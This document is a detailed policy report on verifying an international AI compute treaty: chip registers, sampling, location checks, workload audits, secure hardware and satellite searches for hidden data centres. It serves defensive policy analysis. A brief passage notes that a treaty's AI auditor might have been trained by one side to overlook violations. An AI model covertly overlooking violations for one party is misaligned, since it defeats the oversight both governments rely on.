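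Chip inspectors could use most of these methods. A freeze on movements would work well at large sites, because an hour is far too short to unbolt 10,000 chips and drive them away. Inspectors could also confirm a chip's identity without learning what it computed, much as arms inspectors counted warheads without seeing them. Chip inspectors should not rely on printed serial numbers, which anyone with a label printer can copy. Many modern chips contain a secret cryptographic key, and an inspector could check such a chip's identity by having it sign a random number with that key.

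The difference in scale is enormous. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, while even State B has a million chips. But inspectors need not look at them all. If a share *f* of the chips on a site's list is missing, and the inspectors ask to see *n* chips that they have picked from the list at random, then

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips on a site's list are missing, inspectors who check 300 entries at random have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one chip is gone. The required sample is almost the same for a site with 50,000 chips as for one with 500,000. If only a tenth of a per cent are missing, inspectors need to check about 3,000 entries for the same chance. However, sampling from a list cannot find chips that were never registered.

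The register also lasts only as long as both sides want it. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, and each side relied on its own satellites and spies for the three years before the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

A recent audit shows how chips can go unaccounted for without a register. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) describes how Nvidia audited Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company now on the American blacklist, in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for about $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found about 86,000 of them.

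More than a third of Megaspeed's chips were missing, so checking just ten chips picked at random from a reliable list would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Explaining the gap was much harder. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Outsiders still cannot tell whether 50,000 chips went to China or sat in storage.

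Nvidia was also counting chips it had sold to one of its biggest customers in the region. A rival government would not accept a count from a company with that much at stake, and would want its own people present at the count.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors count the chips on site and then install cameras to make sure none leave. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many buildings, and partly because so few companies make chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the same work adds that states could start such visits almost immediately with existing technology, although the obstacle is getting access to the sites.

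### From the factory to a declared site

New chips are easier to count because few plants make them. A factory prints many chips on each silicon wafer, tests them and discards the faulty ones. A packaging plant then joins the good chips to stacks of memory. Another company mounts the result on a board, an assembler builds the boards into servers, and a shipper takes the servers to a data centre. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal, inspectors would follow the chips through every step, and governments would normally refuse any transfer to a place outside the system.

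The count is easiest to falsify at the wafer stage, because outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips were faulty. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers a month with 60 large chips on each, or 720,000 chips a year. If it declares that 40 per cent work when 60 per cent do, it can hide 144,000 working chips a year while still declaring every wafer.

Packaging is probably where a count is hardest to falsify. Inspectors can compare the logic chips and memory stacks going in with the finished chips coming out. If each finished chip takes six memory stacks, the 144,000 hidden chips need 864,000 stacks, and the cheat has to falsify the memory maker's records as well as its own. Packaging is also a good time to enter a chip in the register, because the chip then works and is worth stealing.

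After packaging, the chips pass through many more hands, and most known smuggling schemes have operated at this stage. Theft in transit matters more as limits fall. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring above 16 H100s, and two stolen eight-chip servers would reach that threshold. The parties could seal the crates, and inspectors at the declared site could check each chip's identity on arrival. If a shipment was a week late, they would know which serial numbers to look for.

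### Inspectors at the missile-factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factories for years. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This included the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The Soviets assembled both missiles at a plant in Votkinsk, and their first stages looked very similar from outside. The United States could not rely on satellites to identify which missile was inside a closed canister leaving the plant.

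The treaty therefore let the Americans keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk gates around the clock, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The inspectors watched the gates and patrolled the fence but could not enter the factory. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop so they could measure its load. The Americans could also X-ray missile canisters and have up to eight a year opened.

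The arrangement survived at least one serious dispute, in March 1990, when the Soviets objected to the new X-ray machine and sent some missiles out unscanned before the two sides reached a settlement. Monitoring under the treaty continued until 2001, and the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under the START treaty until 2009. By then the United States had no comparable missile factory for the Russians to monitor, and Moscow resented the imbalance. New START dropped the gate inspectors and required only 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant.

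A gate works best for a few large objects. Votkinsk made dozens of missiles a year, each too big to hide in a car. A packaging plant may ship hundreds of thousands of chips, and a worker could carry one out in a lunch bag. Guards would have to search people as well as lorries, as they do at a mint. But small thefts would not matter much for a national quota. A thief who took ten chips every working day would have about 2,500 after a year, or 0.25 per cent of State B's stock. The loss of a lorryload with the management's help would be far more serious, but a gate is well suited to preventing that.

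### China's own factories

Beijing would want to monitor the plants that make American chips, most of which are in Taiwan. Taipei would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials at TSMC's plants. Inspectors from a third country or sealed cameras might be acceptable to Beijing, Taipei and Washington, though Beijing might demand arrangements that imply Taiwan is part of China.

China's past chip production is harder for Washington to verify. Washington can check a Chinese declaration of Nvidia chips against Nvidia's records, but it has no such records for Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, so if Beijing declared a figure near the low end, American officials could not show that it was false.

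Inspectors could use wafer purchases, machine logs and electricity bills to try to reconstruct what Chinese factories had made, but a government with a year to prepare could falsify all of these. The records of foreign memory suppliers would be more useful, because they are outside Beijing's control and give a rough upper limit on the number of chips China could have made with imported memory. These records will become less useful as Chinese companies produce more memory of their own.

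Inspectors at the gates would stop the uncertainty from growing, and it would gradually shrink as undeclared chips aged. If chips last five years, 500,000 that China left out of its opening declaration would be nearly worthless five years later. But a state might most want a secret reserve during those five years, so a cautious American negotiator might insist on inspectors at the gates before agreeing to any cuts.

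### Location checks inside the chip

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of delay.

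If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. A slow reply shows very little, since cables take detours and networks get congested. The method needs many servers close to the data centres, and at best it identifies a region, so it cannot distinguish a declared site from a nearby warehouse.

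The *Mechanisms* report regards that vagueness as an advantage, since a state may be willing to reveal a chip's region but not its address. The method's main weakness is that someone who extracts the chip's secret key can put it in an ordinary computer near the server and take the chip anywhere. MIRI notes that the security of current chips isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, and a government trying to cheat on a treaty would be among the best-resourced attackers. A chip also doesn't reply if its owner has disconnected it from the internet, so the parties would have to agree on how long a chip may go without replying before inspectors look for it.

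For these reasons, location checks work better against smugglers than against states. They could still save inspectors time by showing which of several hundred sites to visit first.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters track advanced chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that companies send to a foreign country or move within one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose the mechanism, which could be a timed signal to a server or "periodic on-site audits". An earlier text, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted American companies' certification that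 all their chips were accounted for.

Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner could rearrange the chips before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. New START's negotiators guarded against the same tactic.

The chip industry has doubted that location checks would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country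 a customer's chips are in. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s using signal delay. The industry's claim that the checks are infeasible therefore looks weak when the aim is to catch ordinary smugglers, but the demonstrations are little evidence of whether the checks would withstand a determined government.

Another objection is that the tracking feature would give hackers a new way into the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. This is a reason to keep the feature simple and separate from the chip's main work, but it does not apply to audits.

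By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The defence bill's text came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days.

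The committee's version covers only chips abroad. It would help the United States track a server from Singapore to Shenzhen, but it would give China no information about the millions of chips in Texas and Virginia. The same mechanisms could serve a treaty if the United States also applied them at home and shared the results, but no one in Congress is proposing that.

### How many chips get past today's controls

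Smuggling estimates give some idea of how badly tracking works now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but about a third of China's.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allowed for false allegations and undiscovered cases. That gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The ranges overlap a good deal, but both depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch thinks investigators may have found from 10 to 80 per cent of it.

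Other estimates are of the same order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch cites an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch and the ChinaTalk analyst both built on the CNAS work.

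An error of that size would distort a quota. If State B declared 1 million H100-equivalents but had another 660,000 smuggled ones, State A's real advantage would be 6:1 instead of 10:1. At the top of Epoch's range, it would be below 4:1.

Some of the alleged schemes were conspicuous. Grunewald recounts that a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. Checking the order against Thailand's capacity might have stopped it. Other schemes are harder to trace. According to Chinese financing filings, which the AI developer Moonshot disputes, Moonshot rented banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

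Sellers have also had little reason to look. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had "sources of leakages" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

A treaty would also change China's incentives. Epoch notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so dealers can advertise openly and the police have no reason to stop them. If Beijing accepted a quota, the same trade would break China's commitments, and Beijing could quickly shut most of it down. It could also secretly let a favoured part of the trade continue, which foreign journalists would find harder to detect than open sales in Shenzhen's markets.

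## Checking how declared chips are used

Suppose inspectors confirm that a declared site holds exactly the 10,000 H100s on its register. That is enough if the treaty limits only the number of chips. If the treaty permits inference but restricts training, they still don't know whether the owner is complying, because chips used for inference on Monday could complete 10^24 FLOP of training by Thursday. Inspectors then have to check that the chips did the work the owner declared and nothing else.

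Inspectors may need to monitor even a site that only runs finished models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a treaty also restricts AI research, as the Scher draft does, inspectors must make sure that nobody uses a capable model to do that research, which would require knowing what people ask the model to do.

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

Inspectors can match the chips to the register, trace the cables, seal the racks and install cameras in casings that show any attempt to open them. They return periodically to check the seals and recordings, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. All this equipment already exists. It can show that nobody has added, removed or rewired chips, but it can't show anything about the software running on them.

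Inspectors could learn about the software by reading the owner's code and job records and questioning its engineers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Harack and colleagues cite as a precedent Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies had products to sell to those governments, whereas an AI laboratory has much less to gain from showing its code to a rival power.

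*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year for chips it lets other countries buy. In some of these checks, officials, exporters or accredited auditors could examine how buyers use the chips. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. However, a treaty inspector can't put pressure on a government the way an exporter can on a customer who refuses an audit, by ending sales.

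### Measuring power and traffic from outside the chip

Chips draw power in different patterns for different jobs, so a meter may help to show whether they are training a model or running one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a trial on an Nvidia H200 with sensors on its power supply. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including training hidden within declared inference. This is the right kind of test, but a treaty would need the method to work on many models of chip and in buildings with thousands of chips. The *Mechanisms* report (2024) expresses doubt that power readings alone could reliably identify what a well-resourced state was running. It says the readings might be enough if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then record the power patterns of known jobs.

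Inspectors can also measure how many hours the chips ran and check whether that matches the time the declared FLOP should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting.

In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the owner declares 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of work. At 40 per cent utilisation, that should take 5 million chip-hours. The other 2.2 million would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training, three times the level at which the Scher draft bans training. But an honest owner whose software achieved only 28 per cent utilisation would report the same figures. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. They suggest that inspectors could help inefficient owners improve their software, though this would mean giving technology to a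 rival.

Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that sits on every connection to the outside world and computes a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The rival government receives only the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some fingerprints, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so both can confirm what the device is doing without trusting the other's processors.

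Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. So far they have simulated part of it in software at 39 million bits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits per second. Commercial equipment already processes traffic at comparable speeds, so the larger doubt is whether inspectors could be sure the building had no other way to communicate. The device records only what crosses the building's boundary. It is meant to stop an owner from taking away the results of undeclared work, but it cannot by itself stop the work.

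Recording the traffic between the chips would reveal more, but there is too much to store it all. Baker and colleagues estimate that a recorder on one server's connections would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. Inspectors would have to sample it, and nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from samples that a cluster ran only the declared job.

### Limiting the links between chips

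Inspectors would not need to read the traffic if the cables were too slow for a large training run. The *Mechanisms* report proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The chips could still serve a chatbot, which sends out only text, but the groups could not work together efficiently on training.

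If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token takes four bytes, the group needs to send roughly one megabyte of text a second. Training a model with 100 billion internal numbers across several groups normally requires each group to share about 200 gigabytes of corrections after every batch of data. At one megabyte a second, that would take more than two days per batch, and a training run has many thousands of batches. To keep text output near one megabyte a second, the operator would have to send it compactly, because chat services often add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token.

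According to the *Mechanisms* report, capping the flow of data between groups of chips needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. Inspectors would check the cabling and the devices that enforce the cap. The cap's value depends a good deal on how much training compute the parties allow. A single group of 128 H100s, working alone at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about 600 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre and Miotti would ban, but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so the parties would have to tighten the cap over time, which would eventually interfere with inference, starting with services that send video.

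### Re-running a sample of declared work

If an owner says that a cluster spent March training a certain model, inspectors can repeat a small part of the work and see whether they get the same result. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed this in 2023 as a way to enforce rules on large training runs. The proposal built on earlier research into how a developer could prove that it had trained a model.

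Developers already save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Under the proposal, the owner records the checkpoints and the code and data used between them, and gives the inspectors fingerprints of these records. The inspectors randomly choose a stretch of training between two checkpoints. A data centre that both sides trust loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the same code on the same data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Shavit would also have the chips themselves save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, so that inspectors could ask the owner to show which declared run produced each snapshot. For inference, the inspectors re-run a random sample of users' questions to the model.

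The formula for finding missing chips also works for false log entries. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, a random check of *n* entries finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^n, so about 300 checks again give a 95 per cent chance. For the site with 10,000 H100s, 90 days of work comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. If each entry covers 100 chip-hours, the log has 216,000 entries, and re-running the work in 300 of them takes 30,000 chip-hours, about 0.14 per cent of the original work. A trusted data centre with 100 similar chips could finish in under two weeks.

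The calculation assumes that the owner cannot change the log after learning which entries the inspectors have picked, and that a re-run always exposes a false entry. If a re-run exposes one only half the time, inspectors need about 600 checks. The entries must also represent equal amounts of computing, or inspectors must pick the larger ones more often. As with a chip register, sampling cannot reveal what the owner left out, so inspectors also need the measurements of power, chip-hours or traffic.

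Whether 1 per cent is a small enough error depends on the size of the site. At a site with 10,000 chips, 1 per cent of 90 days' work is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold at which the Scher draft bans training but above its limit for post-training. At a site with a million chips, the same amount of work would be one entry in 10,000, and finding it would take about 30,000 checks. Those checks would occupy about 1,400 chips in the trusted data centre for the full 90 days, equivalent to 0.14 per cent of the site's own computing, so sampling remains practical even at the largest sites.

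Checking declared work by rerunning it requires honest work to give the same result both times. But AI chips do many sums at once and round the results, so small differences in the order of the sums can change an answer. If one honest entry in 1,000 failed to match for this reason, an audit of 300 entries would have a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Accepting small differences would reduce false alarms, but a dishonest owner could then explain away a false entry as a rounding difference.

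There has been real progress in checking how declared chips are used. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports reproducing the outputs of language models bit for bit for four Nvidia chips of different generations, including the H100. The method works with ordinary inference software if the inspector knows certain details of how the owner ran the job. It does not cover training, and someone would have to repeat the work on Huawei's chips before the United States could use the method in China.

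*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that applies a similar idea to both training and inference. It first checks the stored records against their fingerprints, then recomputes a few chosen steps in a secure area of a processor and compares the results. It is meant for companies that pay someone else to adapt a model and want to know that the work was done honestly. Because of this commercial demand, the method could get years of use before any treaty depended on it. However, hostile governments would try harder to defeat it than a dishonest contractor would. Baker and colleagues still list detecting records designed to pass a re-run as an open research problem.

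### Secure hardware in and around the chip

A chip with two features could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model or an answer. The first, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved software. The second, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia's H100 already has a version of confidential computing. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

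This method gives the most detailed view of what a chip is doing, but each government would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed or tampered with. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues found that researchers on small budgets had also broken security features from other leading companies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock is now many times larger than 4 million. Adding new features to future chips would avoid this cost, but Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years for enough of those chips to enter service.

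Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, instead put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor monitors the data going in and out of the chip, and an enclosure around both can disable the chip if anyone tries to open it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. The *Mechanisms* report estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

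Two years later, the pieces are still mostly at the research stage. Cankaya and colleagues cite work in 2026 on tamper-proof enclosures, but chose a design that avoids jointly trusted processors, partly because Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary has not altered a chip during design or manufacture. Simple secure processors would be easier to examine than AI chips, but states would still need to make and inspect millions of them.

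### Switching chips off under observation

If an owner cannot show what some chips are doing, it can turn them off. Inspectors watch the shutdown, seal the power connections, and leave a meter and cameras in place. This is the strongest proof available, since a chip without power computes nothing, and the process reveals no code or data. States could do this now, and the Scher draft relies on it when other checks fail.

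Leaving chips idle is also expensive. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million. If they last five years, 90 idle days waste about $15 million of their value, before counting lost revenue. An owner who broke the seals could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, so the meter would need to send an alarm immediately.

A less drastic option is a licensing system, in which chips run at full speed only while they hold a valid digital licence that expires unless renewed. Harack and colleagues compare three possible licensors. If the rival government issues the licences, it can shut down the other's chips in a dispute, which few legislatures would accept. If the owner's government issues them while the rival observes, the rival can see which chips are active but cannot stop them. The parties could also divide the power to issue licences among several states and require a certain number to agree.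 All three versions need chips or enclosures that reliably stop working without a licence, so they depend on secure hardware that nobody yet fully trusts.

### The RAND and Oxford schemes

No single method can establish both whether the declared work is genuine and whether there was any other work. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, therefore propose six "layers" of checks. They based the scheme on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

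| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Rivals may not trust the chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Nobody can yet reliably match them to the declared work |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity | Large margins of error |
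| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked files | Other states may be unable to check it |

The last three need little new technology. Under the whistleblower scheme, employees would regularly visit a building guarded by the other side, where they could speak in private. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so an employer could not tell who had reported something. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which gives some idea of how many people might know about a violation. Those counts come from before AI did much of the laboratories' research.

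Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", and the combined chance of detection depends heavily on whether they are. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 98 per cent of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But one small, well-guarded team could defeat all three of these at once, in which case they would catch violations no more often than one layer alone. The technical layers are not fully independent either, since both of the external methods need a trusted place to analyse the evidence.

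Harack and colleagues at Oxford describe how that place might work. Devices on the network, or security features in the AI chips, first produce fingerprints of the work in an ordinary data centre. The owner then encrypts the original data and sends it to a second data centre, which the rival governments built and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints and test whether the work complied with the treaty. The inspecting government learns the result without seeing the data. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the facility's memory if someone attacked it.

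The same arrangement could also keep owners from using a model before it has been audited. An audit that finds a forbidden training run is of limited use if the owner has already had the model for weeks. Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting a finished model with two keys, one from each side, so that the owner cannot use it until it passes inspection. However, this would also let an inspecting government delay a rival's product by adding more checks.

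Estimates of the time needed vary by component. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. That is well within the five years they allow for making rules on data-centre computing verifiable. They leave open how much the network scheme would cost and how long it would take to install everywhere. States could start building the neutral data centre now, but it raises security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The *Mechanisms* report says that the great majority of the methods it reviews need years of research.

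Baker and colleagues give no total cost or completion date either. The remaining work they list includes building trusted clusters, designing sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and predicting how much power a given job should use. They want pilot projects first, then attacks by expert teams, and only then mass production. They report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware. Even the higher total is about a thousandth of 1 per cent of what companies now invest in AI each year, so the long timetables may reflect a lack of funding as much as the difficulty of the work.

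### What the inspectors might learn

An inspector who copied an AI model would have the model itself, whereas an American inspector who counted Russian warheads could not take one away. The records that prove compliance also contain training methods worth billions of dollars, private messages from customers, and perhaps questions an army has asked about its enemy.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict is the main reason arms control is so rare. A state wants to see enough of its rival's arsenal to be sure that the rival isn't cheating, but showing that much may also reveal weaknesses that make the rival easier to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is enough to detect cheating without exposing too much. For many weapons, there has been no such level. The hope for AI is that cryptography and trusted computers can prove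 that a state kept a rule without revealing anything else.

If the neutral data centre gave only yes-or-no answers, nobody could steal a model through the audit results. Three hundred such answers contain at most 300 bits of information, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. But a single answer could still reveal a great deal, such as that a military model had trained on maps of a certain coast. Both sides would therefore have to approve the tests, but some of their contents would have to stay secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

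Some questions may need human judgment. Harack and colleagues would let human assessors see parts of the data inside the neutral facility and report only a yes or no. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might then have to avoid working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations. The parties could wipe an AI auditor's memory, but they would still have to agree on who trained it, and each would worry that the other had taught it to overlook something.

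All these protections depend on the security of the buildings and machines. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is currently believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. That weakens the case for secrecy a little, since the most capable spies may be able to steal the models anyway. But a facility that held records from both countries' best laboratories would be an unusually attractive target for spies. The country with the better models, currently the United States, would also risk more.

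### Military data centres

Governments could try to avoid the problem by exempting military sites, but the exemption would cover a very large amount of computing power. If the American armed forces had 500,000 H100s, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half. No rival would accept a limit on training with an exemption that large.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a compromise called managed access. When inspectors visit a sensitive site, the host may remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden violates the treaty. At a data centre, the host could cover the screens and labels but let inspectors count the chips, trace the cables and read the power meters.

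That would work well for checks on hardware, which do not require anyone to know what an army is computing, but badly for re-running declared work, because the computation itself is secret. An army is unlikely to send its targeting questions to a neutral country, however good the encryption is. Managed access also has little track record in the hardest cases. The negotiators designed these rules mainly for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, but no state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

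Harack and colleagues propose research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before the army moved them to a secret location. The sealed equipment would then have to keep providing proof that nobody had altered it, without revealing its location. They also advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can count the chips without seeing, for example, a missile base. Governments could follow this advice at little expense now, while many of the buildings are still being planned.

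If the treaty limits only training, a simpler bargain may be possible, in which the armed forces do their large training runs at sites open to full inspection and keep only small groups of chips, with capped outside links, at secret sites. Inspectors at the secret sites would check cables and seals without seeing any prompts. The armed forces could still run finished models there for intelligence or planning, but they would have to accept slower links and let foreign inspectors know roughly how many chips they had. If the treaty also limited what military models may do, inspectors would need to see what the chips were running, and no present method makes that acceptable to armed forces.

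## Finding undeclared data centres

Every check described so far starts from a site that a state has declared. If State B registers 1 million chips and keeps another 200,000 in undeclared buildings, inspectors could count, seal and audit the million perfectly and still certify a false total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites determines whether verification succeeds. They also expect that, as dangerous models need less computing, this search will become impossible before the other parts of verification do. A power meter on a declared chip works just as well if the treaty's threshold falls from 10,000 chips to 100, but a building with 100 chips is far harder to find than one with 10,000.

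A government may want to hide a data centre to protect it from attack, even if it does not intend to cheat. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. Iran's state media said that the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military operations. Brookings calls data centres costly to conceal, but a defence ministry that had watched those strikes might decide to conceal its own anyway.

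### What satellites can see

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment is often easier to recognise than its building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so rows of them beside a small building look odd.

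A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and satellite images show nothing distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore judge that sites with about 10,000 are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

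Their main evidence is a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). If the program could find half of all small sites, it would miss four in a row only about 6 per cent of the time, so it probably does badly on them. The sample has no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range.

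Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. A national search would also produce false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give analysts about 5,900 buildings to check.

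*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, is more cautious. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and describes publicly available images as better for following construction than for discovering data centres. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, images showed fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer announced a data centre there. The developer said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for only 15.

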